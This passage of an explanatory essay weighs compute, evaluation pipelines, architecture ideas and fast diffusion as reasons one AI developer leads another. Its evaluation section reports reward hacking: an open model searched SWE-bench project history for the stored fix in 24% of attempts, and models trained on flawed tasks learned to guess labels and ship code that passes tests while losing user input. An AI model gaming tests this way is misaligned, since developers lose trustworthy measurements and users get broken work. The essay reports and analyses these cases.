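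Next, the developer gives both versions some post-training so that they can follow instructions, then sets them longer tasks, which **human and model graders** assess. Anthropic's engineering guidance separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. A travel agent model may write that it has booked a flight, but the grader should check whether the reservation is in the database. A request to build a website has many good answers and no single fact to check, so a person or another model has to judge the result. Model judges are faster and cheaper, but someone has to check that they agree with experts. Dubois says this is getting harder because models now outperform most people in some fields, so fewer people can assess them.

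If the model does well, the developer's staff try it in their own work. This **internal use** can reveal faults that nobody wrote a test for, but it is a poor measure of overall quality. Dubois says that opinion inside OpenAI swings between excitement and doubt before a release, and that how people feel on release day depends partly on where they are in that cycle. Internal use also works better for subjects the staff know well. AI researchers write code every day and notice when a model does it badly, but Dubois says he would struggle to identify what needs fixing in a model's legal work.

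**Live trials** test the model with customers. In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares the results. Lambert says developers still use human A/B tests for qualities that benchmarks cannot measure. But by this stage the new data mix is only one of many changes in the model, so the results reflect the combined changes more than the effect of the extra code.

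The developer also runs **regression checks**, repeating older tests to find out what has got worse. More code in the mix leaves a smaller share for everything else, so the model may have become weaker in, say, less common languages. Improvements can also conflict more directly. Dubois gives the example of a user who mistypes a file name. A model trained to follow explicit instructions exactly will try to edit the wrong file, while a person would probably guess what the user meant. After these checks, the developer may settle on 20% code, and would then need to repeat at least some of the tests.

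### What makes a pipeline mature

A mature evaluation pipeline covers the abilities the developer cares about, has little noise, gives results quickly, resists gaming and matches real use. Speed lets a developer test more ideas, and the other four qualities make the ideas it keeps more likely to be good.

Dubois says a model's performance in a field depends on how many people care about the output and scrutinise it, and that OpenAI has to prioritise because few people have the expertise. This is some of the best evidence that evaluation limits a developer independently of its chips, because Dubois has access to a great deal of compute. But Dubois also says compute limits how many fields OpenAI can improve at once.

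Noise can come from mistakes as well as chance. Wei stopped using one popular test of factual questions when GPT-4 became so good that, where it disagreed with the answer key, the key was more likely to be wrong. Mistakes in the surrounding software can be much worse. Lambert describes three bugs in a program for running models that kept Kimi K2 below 20% on a measure of successful tool use. Once engineers fixed the bugs, it reached 99.9%. A developer that made such a mistake during an experiment could reject an excellent model without ever finding out why it failed.

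How quickly researchers get results depends partly on how much effort a test takes to run. Wei believes BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, was informative but never caught on because it needed two kinds of software and took too long to run. Wei also thinks a test should produce a single number, since researchers tend to ignore tests with dozens of separate results.

Gaming includes any way of scoring well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, asks models to fix real problems in public software projects, and a project's stored history sometimes includes the later fix. According to Lambert, one open model searched for that fix in 24% of its attempts. A mature evaluation pipeline removes such shortcuts, checks the work in a separate environment and has people or models read the transcripts.

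Real use is the hardest for tests to match. Yao points out two ways ordinary tests differ from work. They usually give a model all its instructions at once and leave it alone until it finishes, whereas a customer service agent has to keep talking to the customer. They also treat every task as separate, whereas an engineer gets better at fixing a program as she becomes familiar with it. A developer that tests only isolated tasks cannot tell whether its model learns on the job.

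These qualities conflict. Long, realistic tasks are slow and expensive to repeat, so their results are often noisy. Expert review is a better guide to real work than multiple-choice questions, but developers can't use it on hundreds of checkpoints. They therefore run cheap tests on many candidates first and save the expensive ones for the few that pass. This makes the early tests especially important, because a good idea that fails them never reaches the better tests.

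Even an expensive test may not stay useful. OpenAI hired almost 100 software engineers to clean up SWE-bench. Three of them independently reviewed each problem, and OpenAI selected 500 tasks for a version called SWE-bench Verified. The company later stopped reporting scores on it, and OpenAI's Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins explain why in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*. A new review of 138 difficult problems found 49 whose tests rejected correct solutions and 26 whose tests required features that weren't in the task description. Models from several companies had also been trained on some of the answers.

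Watkins says such faults are much easier to find when reviewers can compare the test with a strong model's best attempt. A better model helps reviewers find bad tests and is also a better judge, both of which help the developer build the next model. Like the revenue loop in the case for compute, this feedback loop requires a strong model to start.

### When tests become rewards

Evaluation matters even more in reinforcement learning, where it is part of the training. Yang explains that a test and a training task have the same three parts: a prompt, an environment for the model to work in, and a grader. Dubois says OpenAI could use most of its evaluation methods in training almost as they are. A developer that can measure a skill well therefore already has much of what it needs to train a model in that skill, provided the model succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts.

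Mistakes also do more damage in training than in testing. One faulty question in a 500-question test moves the score by at most 0.2 percentage points, but a faulty training task can change how the model behaves on other tasks.

In an example from Niederman and colleagues, developers collected many training tasks from public software projects and graded the model with each project's existing tests. Some of those tests look for a text box by an internal label that the task description never mentions. The model can pass these only by guessing the label, so training rewards guessing. Training also rewards the model for ignoring anything the tests leave out. Erdil describes models that build a pop-up window that closes and loses whatever the user typed if the user selects text and releases the mouse outside the window. The code still passes a simple test that opens the window, enters text and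 clicks save.

Models can also learn bad habits when the reward leaves out something that matters, such as time. They often run a command that takes ten minutes, keep only the last ten lines of its output, and then rerun the whole command because they need more. Erdil attributes this to training that puts strong pressure on models to save tokens but little pressure to save time. These accounts come from people who build training tasks and read many transcripts. They fit the way reinforcement learning works, but they don't come from controlled experiments comparing models trained on good and bad tasks.

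Once a developer trains on a test, a high score on it is no longer good evidence of general ability. Avoiding the exact questions does not prevent this. Dubois says that building an eval also creates a way to generate training data, and that training a model on similar data soon makes the eval obsolete. The developer that leads in evaluation would then be the one whose team can keep producing good tests.

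Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much computing a single training task uses. They assumed that a model writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, at a price of $15 per million, and makes 64 attempts:

500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. They argue that paying only $100 for the task itself would be a false economy, since a bad task wastes the $2,400. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

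The $15 was the price customers paid for Grok 4's output, which can be well above the cost of running the model. Erdil and colleagues use it because a developer cannot earn that money from a chip that is busy with training. That is reasonable when chips are short and the developer could sell everything they produce, but it overstates the cost when some chips would otherwise sit idle. The argument also fails if spending $1,000 more on a better task hardly improves the model, because the cheaper task is then the better buy.

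### Who gains from the argument

Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It makes the kind of carefully built tasks it thinks developers should pay more for, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job building them. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation, makes a bolder claim: that the teams building frontier models rely on human ratings as their gold standard and leave academic benchmarks to the marketing department. That is hard to reconcile with Lambert's account of developers working to improve about 50 priority tests, or with Dubois's emphasis on model judges. The evidence supports treating human ratings as part of the process, but not all of it.

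Researchers who specialise in evaluation may overrate it too, though they usually have less money at stake. Wei created two widely used tests, and Dubois chose to work on data and evaluation for his first project at OpenAI because he thought they were getting too little attention. But Dubois also runs large training jobs, so he has seen first-hand what both kinds of work contribute.

Spending gives a rough idea of how seriously developers take the argument. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 was about $18.5 billion, based on its accounts for the second and third quarters and the reported figure for the first. Even if it spent the full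 $1 billion, it would have paid far more for compute than for outside training environments.

That comparison leaves out what Anthropic spent building its own tests and tasks. Spending also doesn't show how much an input matters, since a cheap grader can determine whether an expensive training run succeeds. Epoch AI similarly warns that a developer that puts more compute into reinforcement learning without varied, high-quality tasks risks wasting much of it.

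### Comparing pipelines from outside

The most serious objection to the evaluation view is that outsiders can hardly test it. To estimate r for one developer, outsiders would need a list of the changes it considered, including those it rejected, with the test result and the true effect of each. Developers mostly describe the changes they kept. They rarely find out the true effect of the ones they rejected, because that would mean training a full-sized model with a change they expected to fail.

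Public benchmark scores are a poor substitute for internal evaluation. Lambert notes that developers do not disclose which public benchmarks they worked to improve and which they held out. They also use different prompts, software and compute limits. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 6 to 15 points higher when given three to five times as long. A gap of that size between two companies' models could come entirely from different time limits.

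Having the best model doesn't show that a company has the best evaluation, because the model could just as easily be the result of more compute or a better architecture. If we assumed that it did, no result could count against the claim that evaluation decides who leads. A fairer test would look for developers whose models score well on familiar benchmarks but do badly on new ones or disappoint users, which would suggest that they selected for the wrong thing. This test could reveal poor evaluation at one company, but it would not measure how much of another company's lead came from good evaluation.

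Supporters can reply that internal evaluations are an advantage partly because they are secret. A rival can study a released model or read a paper about its architecture, but it cannot see the private tests that the developer used to choose among hundreds of earlier versions. The secrecy is only partial, because researchers take what they know to new employers and suppliers can sell similar tasks to several developers.

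## The case that architecture and other research ideas decide who leads

Good tests can help a developer choose the best idea, but someone still has to come up with good ideas. An idea that doubles what a developer gets from each chip is worth as much as doubling its number of chips, and it may cost very little to find. People who think research ideas decide who leads expect the biggest gains to come from rare breakthroughs, which the bell curve in the earlier example left out.

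### Ideas as compute multipliers

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei calls a compute-equivalent gain a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of 2, a $5 million training run achieves what would otherwise take $10 million. Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10.

If they are independent, small multipliers soon add up to a large one. Five improvements of 1.2 and one of 2 give:

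1.2^5 × 2 ≈ 5

Improvements overlap, so their combined effect is usually smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying gains they had measured one at a time overstated the total effect nearly threefold.

Amodei guessed that all the improvements in a year have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 4. At that rate, a six-month lead in ideas would make up for having half as many chips. OpenAI's estimated compute lead over Anthropic in 2025, 1.9 gigawatts against 1.4, would equal less than three months of progress in ideas.

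Yet Amodei was arguing for restrictions on selling chips to China, and his essay supports the compute view at least as well as the view that ideas decide who leads. He expects companies to spend their savings on training smarter models, so better ideas don't reduce demand for chips. If every developer has the same idea, it multiplies everyone's compute equally, and the one with the most chips stays ahead by the same ratio. An idea can decide who leads only if some developers lack it. Amodei saw little sign of such an advantage in DeepSeek-V3, a cheap Chinese model released about a month before his essay, and said its cost fit the industry's usual trend. He heads a competitor and had an interest in playing the model down, but the argument about shared ideas doesn't depend on his motives.

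### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever makes the best-known case for ideas. He co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab that has focused on research instead of products. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because more data and compute reliably produced a better model, whereas a research project may find nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform what models can do. He said there were now "more companies than ideas" because everyone had copied the same recipe.

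Sutskever's historical evidence is that great ideas have needed little compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 Transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he reckons equal about two of today's.

Dwarkesh Patel objected that people adopted the Transformer because it kept working as they made it larger. He asked how SSI, if it had fifty ideas, would recognise the next Transformer without a frontier company's compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, which strengthens the objection because a small test would have understated that advantage.

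Sutskever replied that SSI had more research compute than people assumed. It had raised $3 billion, and unlike its rivals it did not have to use most of its chips to serve customers. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that OpenAI was thought to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said OpenAI had to divide that money among many projects. His point is fair for any one project, but OpenAI can still pursue far more of them.

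Sutskever also conceded that more compute helps to build the very best system, and that it becomes one of the main things that set companies apart when they all work within the same paradigm. His argument therefore depends on a new paradigm. He thinks it will come from understanding why people generalise so much better than models do, from far fewer examples. He has ideas about this but would not describe them. The DeepSeek, Moonshot and Qwen models of 2026 still belong to the old paradigm in this sense, since their developers train them to predict text and then use reinforcement learning.

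Other well-known researchers have also started laboratories with far less compute than the leaders. Jeff Dean and three colleagues launched Discovery Loop in August 2026, with Google as an investor and cloud partner, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. It estimates that another newcomer, Reflection AI, has contracts for about 0.1 gigawatts. If such a laboratory caught up with OpenAI, that would be strong evidence that ideas decide who leads. But the newcomers are also securing compute. Reflection's deal with SpaceX costs $150 million a month, and Thinking Machines Lab agreed with Nvidia in March 2026 to deploy at least one gigawatt of chips.

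### Using part of the network for each token

The published designs let readers examine how much compute architectural ideas save. In a standard Transformer, each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, known as experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

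DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token. Its main training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, the training compute was:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If every parameter had been active, it would have been:

6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The second figure is 18 times the first, but that ratio overstates how much compute the design saved. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would be much better than V3 if it had 671 billion of them. The fair comparison is with a dense model that performs only as well as V3, which would be far smaller. Drawing on earlier studies, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture of experts roughly halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. On that estimate, a dense model would need about 6.6 × 10^24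 FLOP to match V3, which is enough to train 74 billion parameters on the same text.

Developers have since built larger models that use a smaller share of their parameters at a time. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, gives the number of active parameters in its July 2026 model in the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a much smaller model.

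| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 6 billion | 21 |

The main drawback is the memory required, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At one byte per parameter, V3's weights fill 671 gigabytes, so holding them takes nine H100s. The chips also have to pass tokens to one another, and if the router sends too many to one expert, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Moonshot's announcement (2026) describes routing and optimisation as "first-order challenges" at that level of sparsity, and recommends linking at least 64 accelerators to run the model. An idea that saves computation can therefore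 still favour developers with large clusters.

### Making attention cheaper

Attention becomes expensive when texts are long. For each token it has read, a model stores a key, which later tokens use to judge relevance, and a value, which contains the information to pass on. Developers call this store the key-value cache. In one common design, each layer keeps eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers:

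2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes

With 60 layers and a million tokens, the cache for a single conversation takes about 246 gigabytes, more than three H100s can hold.

**Compressed attention memory** stores fewer or smaller entries. In *DeepSeek-V4*, some layers merge every few tokens into one entry and then read only the most relevant entries. Other layers merge far more tokens at a time but read every entry. Merging loses detail, so both kinds of layer also keep uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens. DeepSeek says the cache is about 2% the size of the common design's, which would be 5 gigabytes in the example. Part of that saving comes from storing most of the numbers in one byte instead of two, which cuts the cache by nearly half but isn't an architectural change.

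At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed. The same spare memory can therefore hold ten times as many conversations of that length, which is somewhat like having more chips during a shortage. The benefit is much smaller for short texts, where attention uses a small share of the computing resources.

**Sparse attention** reduces the number of earlier tokens the model attends to. A lightweight component, the indexer, scores the whole text and selects the most relevant parts. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it scores blocks of four tokens and selects up to 512 blocks, so the compute-heavy step covers about 2,000 tokens out of a possible million. At a million tokens, the Qwen team measured attention as 7.6 times faster for processing a prompt and 4.9 times faster for generating text.

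The model also has to learn to work with the selection. When the Qwen team switched on sparse attention in a smaller trial model, accuracy fell clearly until the team trained the model and the selection together. For the released model, this joint training took about 200 billion tokens, after which it matched or beat full attention on seven of eight general tests.

The indexer also adds computation, and for short texts it can add more than it saves. In *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026), an indexer sped up one of the models only when the model served several requests of more than 64,000 tokens at once. With a single request, it slowed the model at every length tested. DeepSeek's newer *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduces this overhead by reusing one layer's selections in other layers.

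**Linear attention** does away with the growing cache and gives each layer a memory of fixed size. In the version Qwen uses, called Gated DeltaNet, the memory is a table of numbers, S, that links keys to values. For a token with key k and value v, the layer updates it as follows:

new S = αS + βk(v − αSᵀk)ᵀ

The number α, between 0 and 1, makes old contents fade. The term αSᵀk is the value the faded table already gives for this key, so the part in brackets is the table's error. The number β controls how much of that error the layer corrects. The work per token doesn't depend on the length of the text.

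A table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so developers keep full attention in some layers. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has one such layer in every four, and at the end of training the team converted those to sparse attention. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) notes that three linear layers for each full one also did best in Moonshot's experiments, and that an equal split did nearly as well.

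The Qwen team tested the basic design by training three models of 25 billion parameters on 480 billion tokens each. The model with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9% on nine benchmarks, and the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet averaged 53.8%. The hybrid scored higher on eight of the nine, so the design that needs less compute also performed better, at least at that size.

Hybrids bring practical problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning training, says the linear layers make training software harder to build. They also make speculative decoding, in which a fast drafting step proposes several tokens and the full model checks them at once, less effective. Moonshot had to write new software to reuse stored computation when many requests begin with the same text. A developer without good engineers could adopt the architecture and get little of the saving.

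### Architecture and everything that changes with it

Headline gains usually combine several kinds of improvement. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat its predecessor on eight of fourteen benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others, with about a ninth of the training compute. It has roughly a third as many active parameters and was trained on a third as many tokens. Besides the architecture, the Qwen team changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) and recalculated the best training settings. Better data could also account for some of the reduction in tokens. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the ninefold reduction in compute the architecture alone would have produced.

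Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from its compute as Kimi K2 did. The company credits both the architecture and "refined training and data recipes", but doesn't say how much each contributed.

Data may deserve most of the credit for earlier progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Dwarkesh Patel and Han, compares changes in models from GPT-2 to Olmo 2 with improvements in training text over a similar period. It attributes most of the pretraining progress to data, but warns that it would be naive to conclude that work on the models hardly mattered. The model changes also include optimisers and starting values for the parameters, so architecture's share must be even smaller. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that better data may explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. *Most Algorithmic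 Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the same general argument, but points to DeepSeek's compressed attention and a new optimiser, Muon, as signs that other innovations had begun to contribute more.

Outsiders can mistake engineering gains for architectural ones, because both make a model cheaper to run. DeepSeek left its model unchanged but wrote software that lets its chips exchange data while they calculate. It reports that this made typical serving workloads run 1.50 to 1.73 times faster than they did with good existing software. Amodei described DeepSeek-V3's innovations as mostly about engineering efficiency, although the two he singled out, its key-value cache and its mixture of experts, are architectural.

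These distinctions weaken the claim that architecture decides who leads, but they do less to weaken the broader claim that research ideas do. A better way to filter text is also a research idea, and it can improve the performance a lab gets from the same compute, just as a new kind of attention does. But the broader claim is harder to separate from the case for evaluation, because someone who improves a data mix by trying fifty versions needs good tests more than insight.

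### Published designs and secret ones

The obvious objection is that rivals can copy a good design as soon as they read about it. The Qwen team's work shows how well copying can work. Its sparse attention follows DeepSeek's, and the team also tested a DeepSeek method for widening the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In trial models, DeepSeek's method raised the average benchmark score from 50.9% to 54.5%. The Qwen team's variation reached 54.7% and needed less memory traffic, but the published method alone gave nearly all the improvement in scores. Alibaba plans to build its next main model, Qwen4, on the resulting architecture, according to The Next Web's *Qwen4's architecture is here early* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and Qwen also all use the Muon optimizer.

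Copying a model's general design is not always enough to match it. The Qwen team tried removing the information about word order from its model's full-attention layers and saw little difference during the main training. After post-training, though, that version was much more likely to keep writing without stopping. A rival who knew only the general design could have made the same choice and found the fault months later. Such details slow imitators only until someone publishes them, as the Qwen team did.

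The stronger reply is that the best ideas are never published. Companies have a reason to keep a large multiplier secret, and Sutskever's refusal to discuss his ideas about generalisation suggests that some researchers do withhold their ideas. He expects that when one company succeeds with a new approach, the others will learn that something different is possible, but not how to do it. A secret approach would then give a company a lead until its rivals worked it out.

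Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't check how much secret ideas contribute to those models' performance. Amodei gave the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet only as "a few $10M's". The best published designs have not produced the best models. Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two closed models released before it. Secret architectural ideas would explain that gap, but so would more compute, better data or better tests.

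A developer's budget also affects how much its ideas are worth. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the largest gains of the past decade grew with compute, so the biggest developers benefited most from them. A small laboratory with a good idea may have to raise a lot of money to prove it, or a larger company may benefit more from it.

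## The case that no advantage lasts

Chips, good tests and new ideas can each put a developer ahead, but only until its rivals have them too, which sceptics of lasting advantages think never takes long. Developers read published research, hire one another's staff and train on the output of one another's models, and the price of a given level of ability soon falls sharply. If the sceptics are right, compute, evaluation and ideas explain who is a few months ahead at any moment, but not much about who leads over several years.

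### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence for this view comes from open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the trained parameters. Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 with the history of the best closed models. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

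A follower can come close to a leading model with much less compute. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and the model scored 148.2 on the index against GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, less than a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

A more recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), found a similar lag. On its fixed set of tests, the best open-weight model as of 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, were 71 to 130 days behind when they came out. Followers have stayed within a few months of the frontier for more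 than two years, but they have not caught up.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as matching a closed one unless the closed model's lead exceeds statistical error. When it requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grows from four months to six. Epoch AI also warns that closed developers sometimes keep their best models in-house, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. The lag also varies by subject: *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found a longer one for cybersecurity.

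### The price of a fixed capability

The price of a given level of performance falls even faster than followers catch up. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks over three years. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on the GPQA Diamond science test for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

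The rate depends on the test and the method. Roodman and Bye found annual falls of 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

The price of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. The first developer to reach that level would then have only a few months to earn the premium. Open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Epoch AI argues from this that a company can't easily hold its market unless it keeps improving its models or offers something else, such as better integration with customers' software.

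But the leader may be the company that cuts the price, as in the GPQA example, where both models belong to OpenAI. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier developers' models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Falling prices make an old model worth less, but they don't by themselves help a follower overtake the leader.

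### What a follower can skip

A follower may not need to repeat the experiments that take up most of a leader's research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. A rival that knew every useful result in advance could have trained the same models for about a tenth of that amount.

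Rivals don't know that much, but they can learn a good deal from papers, rumours and the behaviour of released models. Just knowing that something is possible helps, because they can concentrate on it. People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Noam Shazeer, for example, presumably remembers which of Google's experiments failed as well as which succeeded. If knowledge spread completely, knowing who trained a model would barely help us predict its performance once we knew its compute and release date.

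Denain and Wu looked for signs of this saving at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that skips exploration should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax spent 23% on them, compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai spent just 12%. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

### Training on a rival's output

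A follower can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they can also distill a competitor's.

Distillation saves compute because finding good answers can take many attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts needs about 100 attempts for each correct solution, while a stronger model that succeeds half the time needs about two. A follower that buys the stronger model's solutions avoids most of that search. It also benefits indirectly from the data, graders and experiments that made the stronger model good.

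In the best-documented case of 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, February 2026). Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic also said that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and that details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations.

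OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, Just Security reports. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, it accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and described one Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). US agencies accused six Chinese companies that month.

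Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its claims. Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved anyone's model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained about 2,000 tokens, they would total about 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 33 trillion used to train DeepSeek's largest V4 model. That is far too little to replace the main training on text, but it could be a lot of material for the later stages, where a model learns to carry out tasks. Distillation is also more useful for following closely than for leading, because someone else has to build a better model first.

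### Diminishing returns for the leader

Even without copying, a follower might catch up because the leader's extra compute buys less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this argument about "meek" models, meaning those that developers train on a small, fixed budget. They start with a scaling law for the loss:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

C is effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra FLOP. The loss can never fall below 1.7.

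Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Every year, cheaper chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4, and better methods make each FLOP go 2.8 times as far. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year on the same $1,000. The frontier developer gets the same improvements and also raises its budget 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years, the gap in loss is:

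gap = 1070 × [(3.92^t × 10^20)^−0.155 − (14^t × 10^20)^−0.155]

| Years | Frontier compute ÷ small developer's | Small developer's loss | Frontier loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, although the gap in compute keeps growing. By then the frontier developer has removed most of the loss that anyone can remove, while the small developer still has plenty left to remove. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With Kaplan and colleagues' older estimate, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

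The formula also applies to two large companies. If one always has twice the other's effective compute, its loss above the 1.7 floor stays about 10% lower, but the absolute gap shrinks as both add compute.

The argument assumes that everyone gets the same improvements in chips and methods, and that loss is a good measure of what matters. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson defend the second assumption partly with benchmarks. Scores on MMLU follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the frontier model pulls ahead for a while, then the small one catches up near the top. They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. By their formula, with a 5% chance of error, the observer needs about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and 30 after ten years. The increase supports their argument, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two, so the observer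 could still tell the models apart easily.

Their data are mixed. The gap between the best models in a fixed price range and the best models overall narrowed. When they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, a result they call inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, because a model trained that way is no longer just approximating a fixed body of human text.

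### When a small gap matters

The same research group later showed that this conclusion depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between the two developers eventually disappears if the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test. Without a limit, the gap can last or grow forever.

The length of task a model can complete is one measure with no upper limit. Suppose a task has n steps, and the model has an independent chance ε of ruining it at each step. Its chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. A model with a 1% error rate can manage 69 steps, and one with 0.5% can manage 138. If the error rates later fall to 0.1% and 0.02%, the difference between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.08 percentage points. But the models can then manage 690 and 3,500 steps, so the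 better model's advantage in task length grows from twofold to fivefold.

Fogelson and colleagues use a simplified model in which the error rate is proportional to the loss above the floor. With the figures in the table, this implies that the frontier developer's model can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as the small developer's after three years and seven times as long after ten, even though the gap in loss more than halves over the same period. But for two companies that differ only twofold in compute, the advantage stays at about 11%, so this reply is much weaker for a developer with a modest lead.

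Whether the advantage matters depends on the use. A cheap phone can already beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program is no more useful for beating people. But it can still beat other programs, and a tiny lead is enough in a winner-take-all contest, such as bidding for a government contract that goes to the best model. Fogelson and colleagues also acknowledge that secret methods could slow competitors from catching up, but not prevent it in the long run as long as developers share some progress.

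### Good enough or best

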